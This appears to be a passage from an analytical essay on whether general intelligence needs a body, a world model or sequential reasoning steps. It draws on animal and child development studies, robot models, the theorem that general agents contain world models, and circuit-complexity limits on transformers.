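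*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, makes a more direct case for embodiment. It points out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that there is a clear evolutionary continuity between complex animal behaviour and our own. From this it hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

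Inferring that intelligence needs a body because every known intelligent animal has one is like inferring that transformers are necessary from a leaderboard full of transformers. Those animals also all have cells, a metabolism and a shared ancestry. Evolution works on organisms that survive and reproduce, so it could never have produced a mind without a body, whether or not such a mind is possible. Octopuses, chimpanzees and humans are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence that intelligence needs a body.

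Someone who starts with a probability of 0.30 that a body is necessary should therefore still hold that probability after surveying the whole animal kingdom.

Language models are the first serious attempts at general intelligence without a body, so their successes and failures are the evidence that the argument about embodiment lacks. But anyone who thinks a body is necessary will deny that a language model is generally intelligent, however well it does, so it can't count as an agreed example of general intelligence. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be key to the "actual" kind. No benchmark could support or refute this suggestion unless the two kinds behave differently in some way that we can test.

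The workshop's participants offer better arguments than the list of examples. Bing Brunton, a biologist, stresses that brains evolved together with bodies and affect the world only through them. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist, thinks intelligence has its speed and flexibility because it evolved to control behaviour in complex physical environments. These are plausible accounts of why animals became intelligent, but the reason a trait first evolved needn't be a condition for having it. Feathers, for example, probably evolved for warmth or display before any animal flew with them, yet an aeroplane can fly without serving either purpose.

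Bakshi includes embodiment among the 23 proposed constraints on general intelligence, but considers the evidence too weak to show that a disembodied system can't achieve it. Bakshi defends the weaker claim that bodily experience provides some cognitive structures that training on language alone can't.

### An agent with a helper

Ma and Narayanan, who think intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment, reject the argument from known intelligences for much the same reason. They argue that any agent with the four properties in their own definition of intelligence would satisfy five established definitions, and that an agent in a purely digital environment could have each property. They see survival as just a long and difficult goal, and argue that a sufficiently rich digital environment could supply equally demanding goals.

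Ma and Narayanan give the example of an agent that earns money online. It writes code, sells data processing and keeps track of which methods pay best, while its human helper transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past websites that block bots. They stipulate that the human only follows instructions, so all the ideas come from the agent.

This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that planning requires a body. It is a weaker argument that the whole system needs no body, because the system relies on the human's. An executive who never touches the product also relies on other people's bodies, and nobody thinks executives lack intelligence because of it, but executives have bodies too, so the comparison can't settle whether a system could manage without any body, its own or a human's.

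The example also has poor coverage, since Ma and Narayanan chose a task that people can do online. Critics object that an agent without a body would lack physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. By that standard, a chess program would count as intelligent because it has mastered its environment. One of their five definitions is based on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a "wide range of environments", and it would be odd to exclude the physical world.

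Most important, they concede that they expect AI to arise first from embodiment. They also accept that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient, and that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to get it. They see this as a practical limit, not a theoretical one. But a claim of necessity is only worth testing within stated resource limits, and within such limits they have nearly conceded that physical intuition requires a body.

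Inefficiency matters even more on Chollet's definition, one of their five. By that definition, an agent that needed a huge amount of data to learn how objects fall would be less intelligent for that reason.

The sociologist Harry Collins takes a middle position in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008). He thinks no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test until someone finds a way to embed it in social life, but that it would need no more than a minimal body. Language models have since passed versions of the test after learning from an enormous record of social life. Collins could reply that those versions were not well designed, and that reading about social life is different from living it.

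### Kittens in a carousel

The best way to find out what a body contributes is to vary it. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963. They raised the kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and the other rode in a gondola that a mechanism moved whenever the first kitten did. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own movement.

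After about 30 hours of this, the walkers put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The riders did neither at first, but could do both after two days of running around freely in a lit room.

Defenders of embodiment often cite this experiment, and it is good evidence that moving under its own power helps an animal learn to use its eyes. But both kittens had bodies, so Held and Hein varied active movement, not embodiment. They also tested only physical skills. The passive kittens recovered quickly, which suggests that they had lacked practice and that their ability to learn was not permanently damaged. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk about but watched moving toy cars learned to avoid the drop, so boredom may have been part of the passive kittens' problem.

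Audun Dahl, Joseph Campos and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human babies in 2013. They randomly chose some infants who could not yet crawl and gave them practice at driving a small motorised cart. These infants became more wary of heights than infants without the practice, so here too they learned something specific about space by moving around.

Children who can hardly move provide evidence about whether thinking in general depends on movement. Spinal muscular atrophy is a better test than cerebral palsy, because the brain injury that causes cerebral palsy often impairs thinking directly. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles by damaging nerve cells in the spinal cord and largely spares the brain, and many children with it never walk. In 2002 Arnulf von Gontard and colleagues gave reasoning tests to 96 children and teenagers with the disease, some of whom could walk. Their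 average score was about 110, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for other healthy children.

Reasoning tests of this kind cover much less of what legs are for than a test of spatial search does. In the same year, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that young children with the disease were no worse than healthy children at finding hidden objects. Walking therefore doesn't seem necessary for normal intelligence, or even for some of the spatial abilities it would most plausibly support.

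The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case, a woman called Madeleine, who was born blind and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, but she was highly intelligent and had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to give computers common sense through a huge collection of written facts, cited her case against Dreyfus. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings and a body that other people could move around in the world, so she could share in much of human life.

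He was right that she had a body. Every child in the studies above had one too, and could feel touch, hunger and pain. These cases show that a person can become intelligent with very little movement, but they can't show what would happen without a body.

### Language models in robot bodies

Engineers have recently tried something close to the reverse experiment, giving a body to a model that developed without one. Bakshi describes two robot models, OpenVLA and pi-0, that start as models trained on internet text and images and then learn from recordings of robots in action. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion" because a child learns to grasp cups before learning the word "cup", while these models learn the word first.

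*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar complaint, calling it "reductionist" to think of embodied intelligence as simply installing large models onto robots. It argues that intelligent behaviour emerges from a continuous loop between agent, body and environment. It also argues that knowledge comes from active exploration rather than "passive data ingestion", which is roughly what the kitten in the gondola experienced.

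If concepts had to come from bodily experience first, a model that learned them from text and images should be bad at controlling a robot. By late 2026 the results were contradicting this prediction. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat the best published results on most of the twelve robot benchmarks mentioned earlier. It improved quickly with some help, as the gondola kittens did, though the kittens learned by moving and the model mostly by studying recorded demonstrations.

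These results are fairly strong evidence that a system can acquire useful physical skills without building its concepts through a body from the start. But OpenAI hasn't published everything that went into GPT-6 Astra's training, so the model may have learned from robot data. Its training text and images also came from people with bodies, which raises the same problem as inherited sensory grounding. And some of the scores depended on generous conditions, such as the extra steps on RoboDojo, which wouldn't help with a task that must be done quickly, like catching a falling glass.

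The twelve benchmarks have limited coverage here too, because they include moving around and handling objects only as tasks written in advance. Paton's list of what embodied systems should manage includes separating an egg yolk from the white and physically supporting frail people. Zador and colleagues' list includes caring for young. A model could do very well on today's robot benchmarks and still be very bad at all three.

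### Three claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean any of three things, and benchmarks bear on them very differently.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A system needs a body for physical skill. | Robot benchmarks | True of performing the skill, almost by definition. Doubtful for learning it, given GPT-6 Astra's results. |
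| A system needs a body to develop general cognition. | Benchmarks in text or on a screen, if the system had no bodily experience in training | False for many particular abilities, unless experience inherited from people counts. Open for general intelligence. |
| A system needs a body to keep its cognition once it has developed. | No existing benchmark. Patients and brain emulation come closest. | Movement is unnecessary. Whether a body is necessary is open. |

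The third claim gets the least attention. People with locked-in syndrome lose nearly all voluntary movement but can remain mentally intact. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking. As with the children, though, the rest of the body keeps working. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who lost access to signals from the body after damage to the brain areas that use them. These patients could still reason logically but made systematically bad decisions. But they had injured brains in normal bodies, so their trouble may have come from other effects of the injury.

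A cleaner test would emulate a developed brain on a computer and vary the body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) discusses whether an emulated brain would need a body and, if so, whether a generic one would do. A faithful emulation might require reconstructing the original body, because hormones and other chemicals affect the brain and some skills may fit only the body they were learned in. But much of that argument concerns whether the emulation would remain the same person. Someone in an unfamiliar body might be clumsy for months and still be generally intelligent. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so this experiment is a long way off.

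Digital agents could test the second claim sooner. Researchers would train two models with the same design and compute, one on text and screens and the other also on experience of acting through a robot. They would then give both models the same tests without the robot, including problems about space, force and unfamiliar objects. If the model with robot experience did better, a body would have helped, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison with different amounts of compute to find out whether the other model could catch up. No such pair exists among the leading models.

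The two sides would also have to agree on what a body is, since Fellous and colleagues, unlike Ma and Narayanan, accept a simulated one. In 1991, Brooks described an airline reservation system as situated but not embodied. It responds to a constantly changing world, but only by sending and receiving messages. The agent that earns money online is situated in the same way, and many of the benefits credited to bodies, such as immediate feedback and a chance to learn from mistakes, may require only being situated.

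The definition of general intelligence matters at least as much. Fellous and colleagues broaden intelligence to adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Under that definition, intelligence requires a body, so no test of a chatbot could show that a body is unnecessary. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed to the same workshop, thinks the term AGI now covers two targets, economic automation (which he compares to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*) and human-like intelligence. He thinks only human-like intelligence needs some form of embodiment.

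Even economic automation may require a body. In 2020 Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. If wages measure economic value, a system that could do all of those jobs and nothing else would fall just short of the "most" in OpenAI's definition. It could still meet the definition by taking over the paperwork in other jobs, or by directing people who do physical work.

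## What a mathematical proof of necessity adds

A claim that an ingredient is necessary applies to every possible system. Benchmarks test only systems that somebody has built, but a mathematical proof can cover all possible systems. Suppose a system has to read any string of 100 zeros and ones and then repeat it from memory. If the memory holds fewer than 100 bits, it has fewer possible states than there are strings, so at least two different strings must leave it in the same state. The system will then give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. This proof applies to brains, computers and machines that nobody has thought of yet, and it requires no experiment.

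The proof assumes a system that must remember any string without mistakes. A system that only had to remember English sentences, or that could make a few errors, would need less memory. To prove that general intelligence needs some ingredient, someone has to replace "general intelligence" with a condition this precise, and critics can then ask whether the replacement is fair.

### Competent agents and world models

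Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent that can pursue many different goals must have learned how its environment works. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can always see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities with a limited error.

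The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, or a set of alternatives where achieving any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

An agent meets the theorem's condition if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The condition doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

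Theorem 1 states that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 8.1) ≈ 0.25 at depth 10 and √(0.5 / 899.1) ≈ 0.024 at depth 1,000. Long goals matter more than a low failure rate. Even if an agent had a failure rate of 0.9, its choices would determine the probability to within 0.071 if it met the condition at depth 1,000.

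The bound is weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the error at depth 1,000 can be as large as 0.0015, which is more than the event's probability of 0.001. The agent may therefore meet the condition without knowing that the event can happen.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 35% of the time. We don't know this figure, but we know the robot is competent. We ask it to push the door 20 times and achieve one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. The robot has to commit to one of them with its first action.

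If r is 6, the chance of "at most" is 42% and the chance of "more than" is 58%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". If r is 7, the chances are 60% and 40%, so it chooses "at most". The robot therefore switches at 7 when we raise r from 0, which gives us the probability, 7/20 or 0.35, without looking inside the robot.

An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, because it can choose the worse goal when the two are nearly equal and still stay within its failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.1, this robot would still have to switch at 7. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch at 6 or 7, so we would estimate the probability as 0.30 or 0.35.

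Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, counts two sub-goals for each trial and one for the opening choice. A goal of depth 10 therefore allows only four trials, which is why the bound is so loose at that depth, while a goal of depth 1,000 allows 499.

Theorem 2 covers agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent may need to know that pushing a door works better than pulling it, but pushing could be better whether it works 90% of the time or 9%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A perfect record on one-step tasks therefore can't prove that a system has a world model in their sense.

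They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being good at everything, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

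Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent doesn't act randomly and can see the whole state of its environment. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both assumptions. The failure rate then has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The bound also gets worse, at about 0.032 for a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 1,001. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, such as choosing between a run of successes and a run of failures.

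An agent must know the probabilities of a world it can't see because, as Cifuentes explains, the goals refer to that world's hidden states. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. After the opening choice, it can move at random, because nothing penalises it for taking a long time. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

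### "Contains" is weaker than "was built with"

The conference proceedings give the work another title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The theorem proves only that the agent contains a world model, although "need" could suggest that engineers have to build one into it. Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that maps its situation and goal to an action, and that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

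An agent could in principle follow a giant lookup table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. It would meet the condition, so by the theorem it contains a world model. We could work out the transition probabilities from the table's entries, but nothing in the agent predicts anything. Such tables are counterexamples to most claims that an ingredient is necessary in every possible system. The theorem still holds for them because it uses "contains" in a weak sense.

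The theorem only partly supports people like Fei-Fei Li who want to build world models. Richens and colleagues argue that, since an agent can't avoid learning a model, developers have less reason to avoid building one explicitly. But a developer could instead conclude that, if any agent that succeeds at enough goals will contain a world model anyway, it may be simpler to train for success and let the agent learn the model along the way. Brooks, whom they cite as an opponent, objected to explicit internal descriptions, and the theorem doesn't require any.

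Part of the trouble is that "world model" has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict the effects of actions, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The theorem applies only to transition probabilities, so it doesn't show that an agent needs to generate three-dimensional scenes.

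Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 illustrates the problem with defining "model" too loosely. It is famous for supposedly proving that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it really shows that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act randomly. By that standard, a controller that takes the same action in every state, such as a thermostat stuck on "heat", could count as a model.

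### Would a person meet the condition?

An argument from the theorem to general intelligence must assume that any generally intelligent system would meet the theorem's condition at some useful depth. An argument from a benchmark also needs a premise linking its result to general intelligence.

People probably wouldn't meet the theorem's condition at depth 1,000 with a failure rate of 0.1. The theorem implies that anyone who did would have to act as if they knew a 50% chance to within 2.4 percentage points, and likewise for every other transition in their environment. Few people know how often anything happens that precisely. At depth 10, they would need to be within 25 points, which seems reasonable for familiar things but would give them only a very rough world model. So the more accurate the world model the theorem guarantees, the less plausible it is that every generally intelligent system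 has one.

The theorem also requires the agent to choose well on its first move, before it has explored. Someone who has just arrived in a foreign city would do badly at this but might still learn the place within a week. Chollet defines intelligence as learning quickly, so by his definition a system could be extremely intelligent and fail the condition in every new environment. The theorem would apply only after the system had learned the environment. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player doesn't know the rules at the start, and a good player might meet the condition after a few levels.

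Meeting the condition is also not enough for general intelligence. A perfect agent in a world with only 20 states would meet it at every depth, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The assumptions about the environment are also unrealistic. They require that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage and death.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

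Other proofs concern the transformer. Computer scientists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and majority gates let the circuit count.

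A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer text makes its computation wider but not deeper. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. This limit holds for any weights, so training cannot remove it, provided that the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text.

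Suppose a transformer reads a long list of shuffles of five cups in a row and has to give the cups' final order. A circuit can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles. The circuit's depth therefore grows logarithmically with the length of the list. Problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth form the class NC1, and the cup problem is among the hardest of them. If a fixed-depth circuit in TC0 could solve it, TC0 would equal NC1.

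Some tasks that look sequential are easier. One example is tracking a light switch that is flipped many times, sometimes only if the light is already on. A conditional flip always leaves the light off, so a shallow circuit can work out the final state by finding the last conditional flip and counting the ordinary flips after it.

### What written steps add

A transformer that writes intermediate steps before answering, known as a chain of thought, gets one more pass for each token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its position on the tape, then looks back to what the machine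 last wrote there.

The power of the transformer depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n.

- With about log n steps, it gains nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal left open a small gain, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list a tighter result that keeps it in TC0.
- With about n steps, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states, including the shuffled cups.
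- With about n² steps, it can find out whether a chain of one-way links connects two points in a network.
- With any number of steps that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using circuits instead of Turing machines.

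These constructions are idealised. They use a simplified form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the network's numbers, with weights chosen by hand. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

### Conclusions that rest on unproved assumptions

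Some of these results are theorems without conditions. Others assume that two classes of problem differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| In one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. | Nothing unproved |
| In one pass, a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of digits can't always find the majority in a long list of votes. | Nothing unproved |
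| In one pass, a transformer can't track the cups through any number of shuffles. | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Some problem is beyond one pass but within reach with written steps. | TC0 ≠ P |

It is not even known whether TC0 equals P, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey. If the two classes were equal, a fixed-depth circuit could compute anything a polynomial-time program can, and the proofs would be no reason to think that written steps extend what a transformer can compute.

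In October 2026, AI systems refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms take only slightly less than exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible and preserves many of the results that relied on the old one, with slightly smaller exponents.

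The refutation doesn't change the table above, because it concerns how long a hard problem takes, while the question of TC0 and NC1 is how shallow a circuit for an easy problem can be. If anything, faster algorithms for 3-SAT help researchers prove limits on circuits, but the limits proved so far are very weak. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) builds on an OpenAI result that some problems with inputs of length m need at least a constant times m√(log m) gates, where √(log m) is about 4.5 for a million bits. These problems also come from a class much larger than P. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved that any problem in NP, which includes 3-SAT, needs more than a linear number of gates in general circuits.

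Still, the episode is a reason for caution, because hundreds of results had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was false. An argument that assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 is much stronger than an argument from a leaderboard, but it isn't a proof.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof that a transformer can't solve a problem in one pass usually shows only that it must get some inputs wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could still get almost all inputs right and score close to 100% on a benchmark. The paper therefore defines the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. It proves that if we erase a transformer's chain of thought and make it answer anyway, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

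In one version of the cup problem, the shuffles belong to a family with 60 possible results, and the ceiling on accuracy is 1/60, the same as guessing. This ceiling depends on an unproved assumption. The problem is in NC1, so an unconditional proof would show that TC0 and NC1 differ, which is still an open question.

Experiments by He and colleagues fit the prediction. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate result got every length right, up to 128 shuffles. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Larger models did worse. On a version of the problem in words, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight when it could reason at length, and at most 3% when it couldn't. Written steps make the problem solvable, but a model can still make mistakes in them.

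The limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. Without written steps, a network with two layers failed at 16 shuffles and one with four layers failed at 64, but one with eight layers still got 88.6% right at 64. A network with enough layers can handle any particular length. The theorem rules out a fixed network that handles every length, but not one that handles every list customers type.

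Trained networks can also score well below what is mathematically possible. On another set of shuffles, a score of 100% was possible without written steps, but the trained networks reached only 25% because training did not find the shallow solution. Someone who saw only that score could easily have concluded that the task requires step-by-step reasoning.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models on real mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. They present this as agreeing exactly with their theorems, but the theorems can't set a limit below 100% on a fixed benchmark, because a shallow circuit could store all 500 answers. The experiment is a good ablation of trained models, but it can't show that no model could solve these problems in one pass.

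### The ingredient that the transformer proofs pick out

The linking premise is more believable for the cup problem than for most hard benchmarks. Almost any adult with a pencil and enough patience could follow the cups through a thousand shuffles, so we can fairly expect the same of a generally intelligent machine. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a system that always answers after a fixed number of layers will fail at some number of shuffles, however it is trained.

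The proof shows that the number of sequential steps must grow with the problem. A model could get these steps by writing them out as text, or from a recurrent layer or a loop over its internal states that runs for long enough. He and colleagues prove that a fixed number of such internal loops is no better than one pass. The proof therefore supports the need for recurrence only in a broad sense that includes writing out steps as text, which chatbots already do.
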